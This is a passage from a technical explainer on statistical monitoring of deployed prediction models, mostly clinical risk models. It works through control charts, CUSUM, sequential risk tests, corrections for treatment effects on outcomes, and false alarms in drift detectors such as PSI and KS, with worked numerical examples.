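If a model makes 1,000 predictions a month for an event with a 5% rate, the expected number of events is 50 a month, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9. The chart's upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, or 50 + 3 × 6.9 = 70.7, so it raises an alarm at 71 or more events. If nothing has changed, that happens about once in 35 years.

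Now suppose the true rate rises by 30% but the model's forecasts don't change. The clinic should expect 65 events a month, which is still below the limit. Each month has only about a 24% chance of reaching 71, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.24, or a little over four months, and there is a one in five chance of no alarm in six months. With 15 more events a month than forecast, about 60 extra events will have built up over the average wait. Label delay can add another month for an outcome measured within 30 days.

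Higher volume makes detection much faster. With 10,000 predictions a month, the expected count is 500 events and the alarm limit is 565. The raised rate produces about 650 events, so the first full month after the change almost always triggers the alarm. A national registry can therefore detect the change in a month, while a single hospital takes more than four months on average.

In practice, the expected count should be the sum of that month's forecasts instead of a fixed 50. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients and the model correctly predicts higher risks for them, the expected count rises with the observed one and no alarm is needed.

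Tracking discrimination takes at least as many events. With 50 events among 1,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the lower three-sigma limit is near 0.63. A model could lose much of its ranking ability and stay within the limits for months. Some small hospitals may report "stable" discrimination only because they have too few events to detect a decline.

A lower limit shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. At two sigma, the clinic's chart would detect the 30% rise in less than two months on average, but it would also raise a false alarm about every three years. That may be tolerable for one chart, but a hospital with 20 models and five charts for each would get nearly three false alarms a month.

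### What a CUSUM gains

The monthly chart forgets everything at the end of each month. Four months in a row with 65 events are much stronger evidence than one, but the chart treats them as four separate non-events. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps the evidence:

S(this month) = max(0, S(last month) + events − 57)

The 57 is about halfway between the normal 50 and the 65 that the team wants to detect. In a normal month the sum falls, but it can't go below zero, so a long run of good months can't hide a later problem. If the monthly count rises to 65, the sum grows by about 8 a month. Suppose the alarm sounds at 17, and three months bring 63, 66 and 61 events. S goes to 6, then 15, then 19, so the alarm sounds in the third month, although none of the three months reached 71.

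These settings give about the same rate of false alarms as the three-sigma chart, so the waits can be compared fairly:

| True rise in risk | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | About 2 years | About 10 months |
| 30% | A little over 4 months | Just under 3 months |

The gain is greatest for small, lasting changes. If the risk suddenly doubled, both charts would usually raise an alarm in the first month. A team that is also worried about overestimation, which is how the kidney-injury models and EuroSCORE drifted, needs a second sum that tracks how far outcomes fall below the number predicted.

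Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, applied a CUSUM chart to a model that detects breast cancer in scans. They tracked the daily share of exams that the model classified as negative and introduced an abrupt drift of 1.5 standard deviations. The chart detected the drift within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. A three-sigma chart would take about 15 days to detect a drift of that size if the daily values followed a normal distribution. But a drift of 1.5 standard deviations isn't small. At 40 exams a day, a volume the study considers, it is a change of roughly 7 percentage points for a model that classifies 90% of exams as negative. The chart also uses no labels, so, like any label-free monitor, it can miss a loss of accuracy that doesn't change the quantity it tracks.

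Even a chart based on outcomes can't show what caused an alarm. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One predicted readmission within 30 days. Its monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O:E) fluctuated without a trend for two and a half years, and may have started to fall in the last year. This could mean that the model had begun to overestimate risk, or that the hospital had got better at preventing readmissions (staff who act on a forecast can also prevent the event it predicts).

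The other model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. Its measure was the number needed to screen, the number of flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case. The median was 19 during the first year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021 because the model began to be run on a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patients the figure was 22, so the model's performance for them had hardly changed. Any control chart would have raised an alarm, but only someone who knew about the decision to broaden the group could have interpreted it.

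### Following the calibration curve

A monthly O:E can miss errors that cancel out, as in the third column of the first table. *Calibration* (2019) recommends calibration curves, which compare forecasts with outcomes across the range of risk, but notes that they need large enough samples. One solution is to check calibration on a window of recent cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* did this for COVID-19 patients in New York City, using the latest 2,000 patients each time another 500 had arrived and updating the model if the error exceeded a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals. But 2,000 patients would be two months of data for the invented clinic, and a fixed window is either too short to detect small changes or too long to react quickly.

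Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used a method that adjusts the window to the data. It works like this:

1. Start with a calibration curve, which is the line with intercept a and slope b from the beginning of this section.
2. When a patient's outcome arrives, move a and b slightly in the direction that would have fitted that outcome better.
3. Record the gap between the model's forecast for the patient and the risk that the current curve gives. This is the patient's calibration error.
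4. Keep a window of recent errors. Compare its older part with its newer part at many possible dividing points. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, raise an alarm and drop the older part.
5. Use the remaining window, which now holds recent cases, to update the model.

In step 2, suppose that a patient with a forecast of 10% has the event. With a step size of 0.01, a rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.009. If the patient doesn't have the event, a falls by 0.001. When the true risk is 10%, these moves cancel out on average. When it is 15%, a creeps upwards by about 0.0005 per patient until the curve fits again. (The real method also adapts the step size as it goes.)

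The window in step 4 grows while nothing changes, which makes the comparison more sensitive, and shrinks after an alarm. The test is one-sided, so an improvement in calibration doesn't trigger it. After an alarm, a further test determines the mildest sufficient repair: leaving the model alone, correcting the intercept, correcting the slope as well, or fitting a more flexible curve.

The researchers ran this surveillance on 1.7 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 and followed the models to 2023. The surveillance led to two recalibrations for the model of death within 30 days, four for pneumonia and six for readmission, which is a manageable workload over ten years. All three models needed recalibration in 2014, the first year of use. The pneumonia model may have needed it from the start, because its O:E on held-out cases from 2013 was already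 0.92. In 2020, the first pandemic year, the readmission and pneumonia models each needed two recalibrations.

The recalibrations kept the calibration of the death and pneumonia models stable but didn't restore their accuracy. They restored both for the readmission model but left it less sensitive than it was at the start. A team mainly worried about missing readmissions might have preferred the uncorrected model.

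The alarm also monitored only the population as a whole. The pneumonia model's accuracy declined faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both groups but did not close the gap. Separate charts for each group would show such a gap, but each chart would have fewer cases. Women had only 9% of these operations, so even in this huge dataset the study's quarterly figures for them are far less certain than those for men. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that smaller hospitals could pool their data through regional exchanges, which would also help with small patient groups.

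### Looking as often as one likes

A standard significance test is designed for one look at the data. Repeating it every month makes a false alarm more likely, just as testing many features does. At the 5% level, twelve monthly tests, each on new data, have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Retesting all the data as it accumulates also increases the chance, but more slowly because the tests share data. Control charts allow for false alarms and set the average time between them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* offers a stronger guarantee: the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level δ, even if someone checks after every case for years.

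The method compares two bounds on the model's average loss, which can be its error rate, its Brier score or any other measure with fixed limits:

1. From labelled validation cases, calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance τ, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L on the error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + τ.

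Everything depends on L, which has to be valid at all times at once. One way to get it is to imagine a gambler who doubts that the error rate is as low as 15%. She starts with £1 and, before each case, chooses a stake λ. Her money is then multiplied by

1 + λ × (loss − 0.15)

where the loss is 1 if the model errs and 0 if it is right. If the error rate really is 15% or less, the bets don't favour her, and a theorem about fair games limits the chance that she ever turns £1 into £20 to one in twenty, however long she plays. If she does reach £20, one can reject 15% at the 5% level. L is the lowest error rate that such a gambler has not yet discredited.

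With λ = 1, every error multiplies her money by 1.85 and every correct answer by 0.85. If the true error rate is 30%, she reaches £20 after roughly 40 cases. If it is 20%, she needs more than 300, even with the best stake. A related method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also detects larger increases in average loss sooner.

In experiments with altered images, the test separated harmful changes from harmless ones. A digit classifier received clean images, blurred images, images with zigzags drawn across them, and images in which the digit had been moved. A person would find the moved digits the easiest to read, but they were the only images that consistently triggered the alarm. The alarm was correct, because the network had never learned to handle digits out of place. With photographs in fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

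The guarantee holds however the data change, and labels may arrive late or in batches. One drawback is that uncertainty about the model's original performance adds to the tolerance. In the paper's simulations, it added about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 validation cases. Except by chance, a model with a 10% error rate in validation and a tolerance of 5 points could not trigger an alarm until its error rate exceeded 17.5%. More validation cases before deployment would reduce the added margin.

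The second drawback comes from averaging. If the error rate can vary over time, L refers to the average since deployment, which rises slowly when a model fails after a long good record. L therefore gives poor early warning for such a model. Suppose the model errs 10% of the time for a year and then jumps to 30%. The average doesn't pass 17.5% for another seven months. After three good years, it would take almost 22 months.

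One remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. A test that began last month doesn't average recent results with years of good performance. However, the combined method no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because starting new tests indefinitely will eventually produce one. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm and a new test starts every month, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 months. A control chart offers the same kind of guarantee, but this method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the data.

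### Making a few labels go further

All these methods are limited by the number of outcomes. Where a label requires an expert's time, another model can produce approximate labels for almost nothing, but nobody knows how far to trust them after a shift. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct a large number of model-made ones:

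estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by the labelling model + (true error − error judged by the labelling model), both on the labelled cases

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,500 questions and a second model marks 12% of the answers wrong. Experts check another 100 answers and find 20 wrong, but the second model marks only 14 of the same 100 wrong. It undercounts errors by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the chatbot's error rate is 12 + 6 = 18%.

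The estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is bad, as long as the checked answers are a random sample of the same stream. A good labelling model makes the estimate more precise. If the experts and the labelling model disagree on 10 of the 100 answers, the standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 points for the experts' labels alone. The model's 1,500 judgements therefore improve precision about as much as 55 extra expert labels would.

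Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the sequential test described above and keep the test's guarantee about false alarms. A weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the labelling model. The monitor calculates the best value of η from earlier data only, because using the current batch would bias the estimate.

The test gave the method one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. The table shows when the average error since the start passed the limit and when each monitor raised an alarm.

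| | Limit passed | True labels only | With model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About 800 | About 760 |
| Language model facing harder questions | Step 280 | About 530 | About 500 |

A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm in the photograph experiment.

In the language-model case, a small model answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, common sense and other subjects. From step 200 onwards, the researchers added questions that a larger model had got wrong. Model-made labels cut the delay after this change from about 330 steps to about 300, a small saving of about 30 expert labels. The tests also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most hospitals would want, and a stricter setting would lengthen all the delays.

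Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. Among the five tested in the language-model experiment, the weakest led to an alarm at step 509 on average and the strongest, GPT-4.1, at step 450. With a poor labelling model and a fixed weight, the monitor could be slower than one that used only the true labels. When it could adjust the weight, it was about as fast as that monitor because it learned to ignore the bad labels.

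## What if acting on the predictions changes the outcomes?

Control charts and calibration curves use outcomes to judge whether forecasts were right, which can mislead when staff act on the forecasts. If an alert about septic shock leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the records show an alert with no septic shock after it, as they would for a false alarm.

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of a complication for 200 of a hospital's 1,000 monthly patients and a 5% risk for the other 800, and both figures are right. Without treatment, 80 of the high-risk patients and 40 of the others would have the complication. The hospital then deploys the model, and doctors give all 200 high-risk patients a treatment that halves their risk. This prevents 40 complications a month, but the model now looks worse. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) among high-risk patients is 0.5,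 and the AUROC for all patients falls from 0.77 to 0.66.

Researchers call this problem "performativity" or "confounding medical interventions". It can make a good model look broken, and it can also hide a real failure. The table shows four situations for the 200 flagged patients:

| | Before deployment | Model right, treatment works | Model wrong, treatment useless | Model wrong, treatment works |
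|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast risk | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| True risk without treatment | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Complications that occur | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| O:E | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The second and third situations produce the same outcomes, although the model is right in one and predicts twice the true risk in the other. In the last situation, the risk to flagged patients has doubled, perhaps because of a new infection, but treatment reduces complications to the number the model predicted. A chart that had shown 0.5 for months would return to 1.0, and staff might think the model had become accurate again.

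Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe a simulation of how large the distortion can get. They took a published model that uses electronic health records and altered the records in two steps:

1. If the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added one with a set probability.
2. If that patient had gone on to have the bad outcome, they erased it with another set probability, as if the intervention had worked.

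The model's true AUROC was 0.86 and its AUPRC was 0.36. As the two probabilities rose towards 1, the measured values fell to 0.24 and 0.00. The AUROC fell below 0.5, the level of chance, because most of the remaining cases were ones the model had missed. These figures are a limiting case, since in reality staff don't respond to every alert and treatments don't always work.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

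A team that interpreted the O:E of 0.5 as model error might retrain the model, which would then predict a 20% risk for the 200 patients. If doctors treat only patients above 30% risk, they would stop treating this group, and complications would rise from 40 back to 80 a month. The next retraining would restore the 40% forecast and the treatment, and the cycle would repeat.

University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study of this problem by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, retraining a mortality model once lowered its specificity (the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged) by 9% to 39%, with sensitivity held at 90%. A new model can also lose specificity if doctors are already acting on another one. A mortality model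 built after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

Scotland has a national score for the risk of emergency admission, which general practitioners (GPs) can look up for their patients. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version built from records for 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see the old version's scores. If GPs prevented some admissions among patients with high scores, the new version may underestimate the risk for similar patients who get no extra help.

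### A better AUROC can accompany harm

Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. It uses a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

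As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy for everyone, 70 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive six months. Under the new policy, survivors in the fast-growing group fall to 20. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

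Whether a change in AUROC is good therefore depends on whom doctors treated before deployment. If they treated nobody and now treat high-risk patients, a lower AUROC means the model has helped. If they treated everybody and now treat only patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUROC means it has done harm. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case with an unchanging mix of two kinds of patients. They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed outcomes and so was useless for deciding treatment. This assumes that nothing else has changed, unlike in the last column of the table.

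### When only flagged cases are tested

A forecast can also determine which outcomes get recorded. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, nobody finds the disease in the rest. Statisticians call this verification bias, a form of selective labelling. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 200 patients, including 70 of those with the disease. Biopsies of the flagged patients confirm the 70 cases, but the other 30 go unrecorded, so the model's sensitivity on recorded cases is 100%. Later it flags only 100 patients, including 50 with the disease. It now misses 50 cases instead of 30, but its sensitivity on recorded cases is still 100%, and the share of alerts that are correct has risen from 35% to 50%.

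Testing some unflagged patients at random would reveal missed cases, but it would also mean many unnecessary biopsies. In this example, 100 random biopsies a month would find about four cases before the change and six after it, and it would take many months to distinguish that increase from chance.

A forecast can even influence the label. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a model has rated at high risk of readmission. This would make the model look more accurate than it is.

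### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct remedy for altered outcomes is to calculate every forecast but hide the alert for a few randomly chosen patients. If doctors treat these patients as they would have without the model, the patients' outcomes show whether the forecasts are right. Their complication rate would also distinguish all the situations in the table, because it would be 40%, 20% or 80% depending on the situation.

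Suppose the invented hospital withholds one alert in 20, or ten a month. After ten months it has 100 patients whose alerts were withheld, enough to estimate a 40% risk to within about 10 percentage points. If the model and the treatment both work, about 20 of these patients will have had a complication that treatment would have prevented. Ansari and colleagues consider this a serious ethical problem once a model is part of standard care.

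A regression-discontinuity design can measure the effect of alerts without withholding them. If doctors receive an alert only when the forecast exceeds 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike apart from the alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes shows its effect. The design reveals little about patients far from the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) notes that the usual design also fails if the model learns from earlier patients, because later forecasts then depend on earlier treatments. It proposes a version for such models and tests it in simulations of cardiovascular risk.

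### Correcting for the treatment

Another option is to include treatment as an input to the model, but this can backfire. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so an ordinary model may learn to associate treatment with high risk. It would then raise its risk forecast for a treated patient even though the treatment lowers the true risk.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the model has prevented and add them back:

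share of alerts that are correct = share followed by the outcome + outcomes prevented per alert

In the hospital example, 20% of alerts are followed by a complication. The treatment prevented complications after another 40 of the 200 alerts, or 20%, so the corrected figure is 40%. To estimate the number prevented, a team needs to know how many more patients received the treatment after deployment and how much the treatment lowers risk.

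They tested the correction in a simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians, varying how strongly alerts influenced treatment. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the uncorrected estimate of the share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values. The simulated model never got worse, so the test shows that the correction prevents a false appearance of decline, but doesn't show whether it would reveal an actual decline.

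The correction also depends on the estimated effect of treatment. In the table's third situation, a hospital that wrongly believes the treatment lowers risk by 20 points would correct 20% to 40% and conclude that the model is fine. If treatment works but the hospital overestimates its effect as 25 points instead of 20, the corrected figure would be 45% instead of 40%. The error is smaller when alerts lead to few extra treatments. If intensive care is always full, for example, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many patients do, so an error in the estimated effect mostly cancels out, provided the error was the same before deployment.

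A hospital's records may also lack the necessary detail. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that they may not show whether a doctor used the model for a given patient, and that even a record that the doctor used it doesn't show how they responded.

### Checking only untreated patients

A monitor could instead ignore everyone who received treatment, but the error rate among untreated patients can change even if the model is as good as before. As doctors come to trust a model, they treat more of its high scorers, which changes the mix of untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a CUSUM chart to check whether outcomes have changed among untreated patients with the same score.

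This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to the patients' risk without treatment. If doctors also consider other recorded factors, the monitor can compare patients who match on those too. The second is that any bias from doctors using unrecorded information stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a score of 40% might have a risk of only 30%, because doctors recognise and treat the sicker ones. If that 10-point gap stays constant and the untreated patients' risk rises to 45%, the whole group's risk has also risen by 15 points.

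The researchers simulated doctors with low, medium and high trust in the model, who treated a patient with a 70% forecast about half the time, 70% of the time and 99% of the time, respectively. The forecasts then became wrong, mostly for patients with the highest scores. The new chart raised an alarm later when trust was higher because fewer of these patients went untreated. A rival chart, which gave more weight to untreated patients who had been likely to get treatment, never detected the change at high trust, even though the researchers gave it the exact treatment probabilities. When the forecasts also became wrong for patients with low scores, who rarely got treatment, trust had little effect on when the new chart raised an alarm.

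In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on a risk factor that the monitor had no data on. When they did so just as the model failed, the chart's power to detect the failure dropped by 30%. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model failed. But a new disease could make a model less accurate and change how doctors treat patients at the same time.

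They also applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using data from the University of California, San Francisco. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible causes include the pandemic and a change in the use of anti-nausea drugs. The researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, so this one alarm is weak evidence that the method works.

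### Choosing what to measure

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared several measures in simulations of a readmission model. Doctors could schedule a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one, and the model predicted the risk under each option. The researchers tested twelve changes in the relation between patients and outcomes, each occurring at step 500 of 4,000. They set each corrected chart to have a 10% chance of a false alarm, and ran it both on ordinary data and on data in which appointments were assigned partly at random.

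An uncorrected chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because acting on the model had already lowered the share of correct alerts before anything went wrong. In other cases it was among the slowest.

The best corrected chart tracked whether forecasts were too extreme, both overall and in chosen groups of patients. It consistently beat charts that tracked the share of correct predictions, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. But it is harder to interpret, and it may raise an alarm because the model was never well calibrated for some small group.

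Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one. Doctors normally scheduled fewer appointments, so randomising produced more data on patients with appointments and less on the rest. With the best chart, randomised and ordinary data worked about equally well. But real doctors may use hidden information about patients' risk, which the simulated doctors didn't.

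Some measures need no correction. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment doesn't distort the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay well), provided the model affects care only through its alerts. In the hospital example, it is 95% before and after deployment. If the risk for unflagged patients doubled to 10%, the value would fall to 90%, so a hospital could use it to detect a rise in missed cases. But it doesn't measure whether the alerts are correct, and it becomes misleading if doctors take the absence of an alert as a reason not to treat.

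A hospital could also track overall patient outcomes, which the model is meant to improve. But outcomes can also improve because of the season or better care, and they can fail to improve because doctors ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer.

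## How much does an alarm, or the lack of one, tell you?

An alarm or a week without one is evidence about whether a model is working, but neither is proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often harmful shifts occur, the monitor's power and its false-alarm rate.

Suppose 200 hospitals each run a weekly test for 50 weeks. A harmful shift starts in 1% of weeks, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The 10,000 tests turn out like this:

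| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No harmful shift | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Chance of harm | 14% | 0.2% | 1% |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms occur in weeks with real harm, because weeks without harm are much more common. Each hospital gets about three alarms a year, and six in seven are false. In a week without an alarm, the chance of harm is 0.2%, compared with 1% overall.

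The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of harm after an alarm = odds before × power / false-alarm rate

odds of harm after silence = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here an alarm multiplies the odds of a harmful shift by 16, and the lack of one multiplies them by 0.21. The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If a hospital has just replaced its laboratory equipment and staff put the chance of a harmful shift that week at 20%, an alarm raises it to 80% and no alarm lowers it to 5%. This is a good reason to record operational changes alongside the monitor's output.

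Harmless shifts make an alarm even weaker evidence of harm. Suppose a harmless shift also starts in 10% of weeks, and the test detects harmless shifts as reliably as harmful ones. The number of alarms rises from 575 to 1,325, but harmful shifts still cause only 80 of them, so the chance that an alarm reflects a harmful shift is now 6%.

### What a quiet monitor means

If the harm is pure concept shift and the monitor is label-free, power can equal the false-alarm rate, as proved earlier. Both multipliers are then 1, so the chance of harm stays at 1% whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

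Most teams don't know which kind of shift they will get. If half of harmful shifts are of this undetectable kind, the test's overall power is 42.5%. An alarm then means an 8% chance of harm, and the lack of an alarm lowers the chance only to 0.6%.

The difference grows over time if a shift lasts until someone fixes it. Over ten weeks, the chance that a harmful shift has started is almost 10%. If the monitor can detect every kind of shift, ten quiet weeks reduce this to about 0.3%, because the monitor would have had to miss a lasting shift in several tests. If half of the shifts are undetectable, ten quiet weeks leave about 5%, nearly all from those shifts. More quiet weeks wouldn't lower that figure, since the chance that an undetectable shift has started keeps growing.

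The lack of an alarm also means little if the sample is small. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) simulated a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation in one variable, which would be 5 points for blood pressure with a standard deviation of 20. A test based on the population stability index (PSI) detected the rise 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000. If a harmful shift is like this one, the lack of an alarm lowers a 1% chance of harm to about 0.7% with 200 cases and to 0.04% with 1,000.

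Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends, as a rule of thumb, calculating the test's power for the smallest change that matters and treating the lack of an alarm as uninformative if the power is below 80%. Calculating the power is good advice, but the cutoff is too strict, because the lack of an alarm from a test with 60% power still cuts the odds of harm by more than half.

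### Many features, many days

The 5% false-alarm rate in these examples applies to the whole weekly check. If the check tests K independent features at level α without a correction, the rate rises to 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 51% for 14 features at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni level of 0.05/14, or about 0.36%, brings it back to 5%. But a test that would detect a change 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 46% of the time at the stricter one. The table assumes that each harmful shift changes just one of the 14 features:

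| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm in a week without harm | 51% | 5% |
| Chance of an alarm in a week with harm | 90% | 48% |
| Chance of harm after an alarm | 1.7% | 9% |
| Chance of harm after silence | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Without a correction, an alarm barely changes the odds of harm. With the correction, an alarm is stronger evidence of harm, but silence is weaker evidence of safety. Both columns are less informative than the original test, in which the chance of harm was 14% after an alarm and 0.2% after silence. Adding the other 13 features caused that loss, so it helps to leave out features that nobody expects to matter. Alternatively, about 80% more cases would restore the power to detect a change in the one feature.

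Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict when several features have changed. It works like this:

1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/K, the second with 2α/K, the third with 3α/K, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flag that feature and all those before it.

Suppose 14 features are tested, the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.2. Bonferroni flags two features. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, because 0.009 is below 3 × 0.05/14 = 0.011 and 0.012 is below 4 × 0.05/14 = 0.014. On average, at most 5% of the features Benjamini–Hochberg flags will be false alarms. But when nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm as often as Bonferroni does, and when only one feature has changed, it is hardly more likely than Bonferroni to detect the change.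 It is most useful for choosing which features to investigate.

Correcting for the number of features tested doesn't correct for the number of days, so a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate still produces about 18 false alarms a year. To get that down to one a year, the team would have to test each of the 14 features at about the 0.02% level, and the power to detect the same change would fall to 18% a day. If the change lasts, the test has another chance to detect it each day, so the average wait for an alarm is under six days, compared with just over one day with the 5% daily rate. A fault that lasts only a day would usually go undetected.

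### Alarms on thirty unchanged days

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) counted false alarms. It drew 30 daily batches at random from a census dataset with 14 features and compared each with the full dataset, so any alarm was false. For PSI, it used ten bins and a common alarm threshold of 0.2. The table gives the average number of alarm days over five repeats, next to the number theory predicts.

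| Cases per day | Alarm days out of 30 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The prediction uses an approximation that Karasan and Hekimoğlu set out. When nothing has changed, PSI with B bins behaves like

(1/m + 1/n) × a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

where m and n are the two sample sizes. For 50 new cases and a very large reference sample, the first factor is about 1/50 = 0.02. With ten bins the chi-squared variable has nine degrees of freedom and an average of 9, so PSI averages 0.18 although nothing has changed. It passes 0.2 when the chi-squared variable passes 0.2/0.02 = 10, which happens 35% of the time. The chance that all 14 features stay below the limit is 0.65^14, or 0.2%, if the features are independent. So the monitor should raise an alarm on 99.8% of days.

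For larger batches, the theory predicts far fewer alarms than Singh found. Karasan and Hekimoğlu note that the approximation requires at least five expected cases in every bin and no empty bins, but census features such as country of birth have many rare categories. If a category makes up 2% of the reference data, a batch of 100 will contain nobody from it on 13% of days. The logarithm in the formula is then undefined, so software typically replaces the zero with a tiny share. If that share is 0.01%, the empty bin alone adds 0.105 to PSI, more than half the limit. Empty bins probably explain most of the extra alarms, though Singh didn't test this.

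The other detectors raised few false alarms. At 200 cases a day, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test averaged 0.2 false-alarm days out of 30. It still detected a gradual 10-year rise in age on 68% of the days after the rise began, and PSI detected it on 66%. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with its default settings detected no shift, even a 20-year rise, so the lack of an MMD alarm was no evidence that the data were stable.

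Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. In theory it does both, but the paper's results don't show either effect. Its detailed no-drift results give identical counts with and without the correction, for every detector and batch size, and its detection results include no corrected versions. The paper also uses the wrong corrected significance level, 0.007 instead of 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The KS counts are puzzling too, because if a significant result for any of 14 independent features triggered an alarm, an uncorrected test would raise one on about 15 of the 30 days. The "standard" version may already have included a correction, but the paper doesn't state its alarm rule.

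### Limits for small and large samples

A fixed PSI limit can also err in the opposite direction, because chance affects PSI more in small batches than in large ones. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.34 in 5% of batches of 50, above 0.017 in 5% of batches of 1,000, and above 0.0017 in 5% of batches of 10,000. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) observes that following the usual limits means rebuilding a credit model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

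Switching to p-values solves the first problem but creates a new one, because a trivial change can be highly significant in a large sample. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built a model and are now 50.5% men. With 100,000 customers, a KS test gives a highly significant p-value of 0.15%, but with 1,000 customers the p-value would be about 75%. This matters for banks because, according to the paper, some of them score millions of customers a month.

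An effect size measures how big a change is without regard to the number of cases. For a category whose share goes from q to P, du Pisanie and colleagues use

|P − q| / √(q(1 − q))

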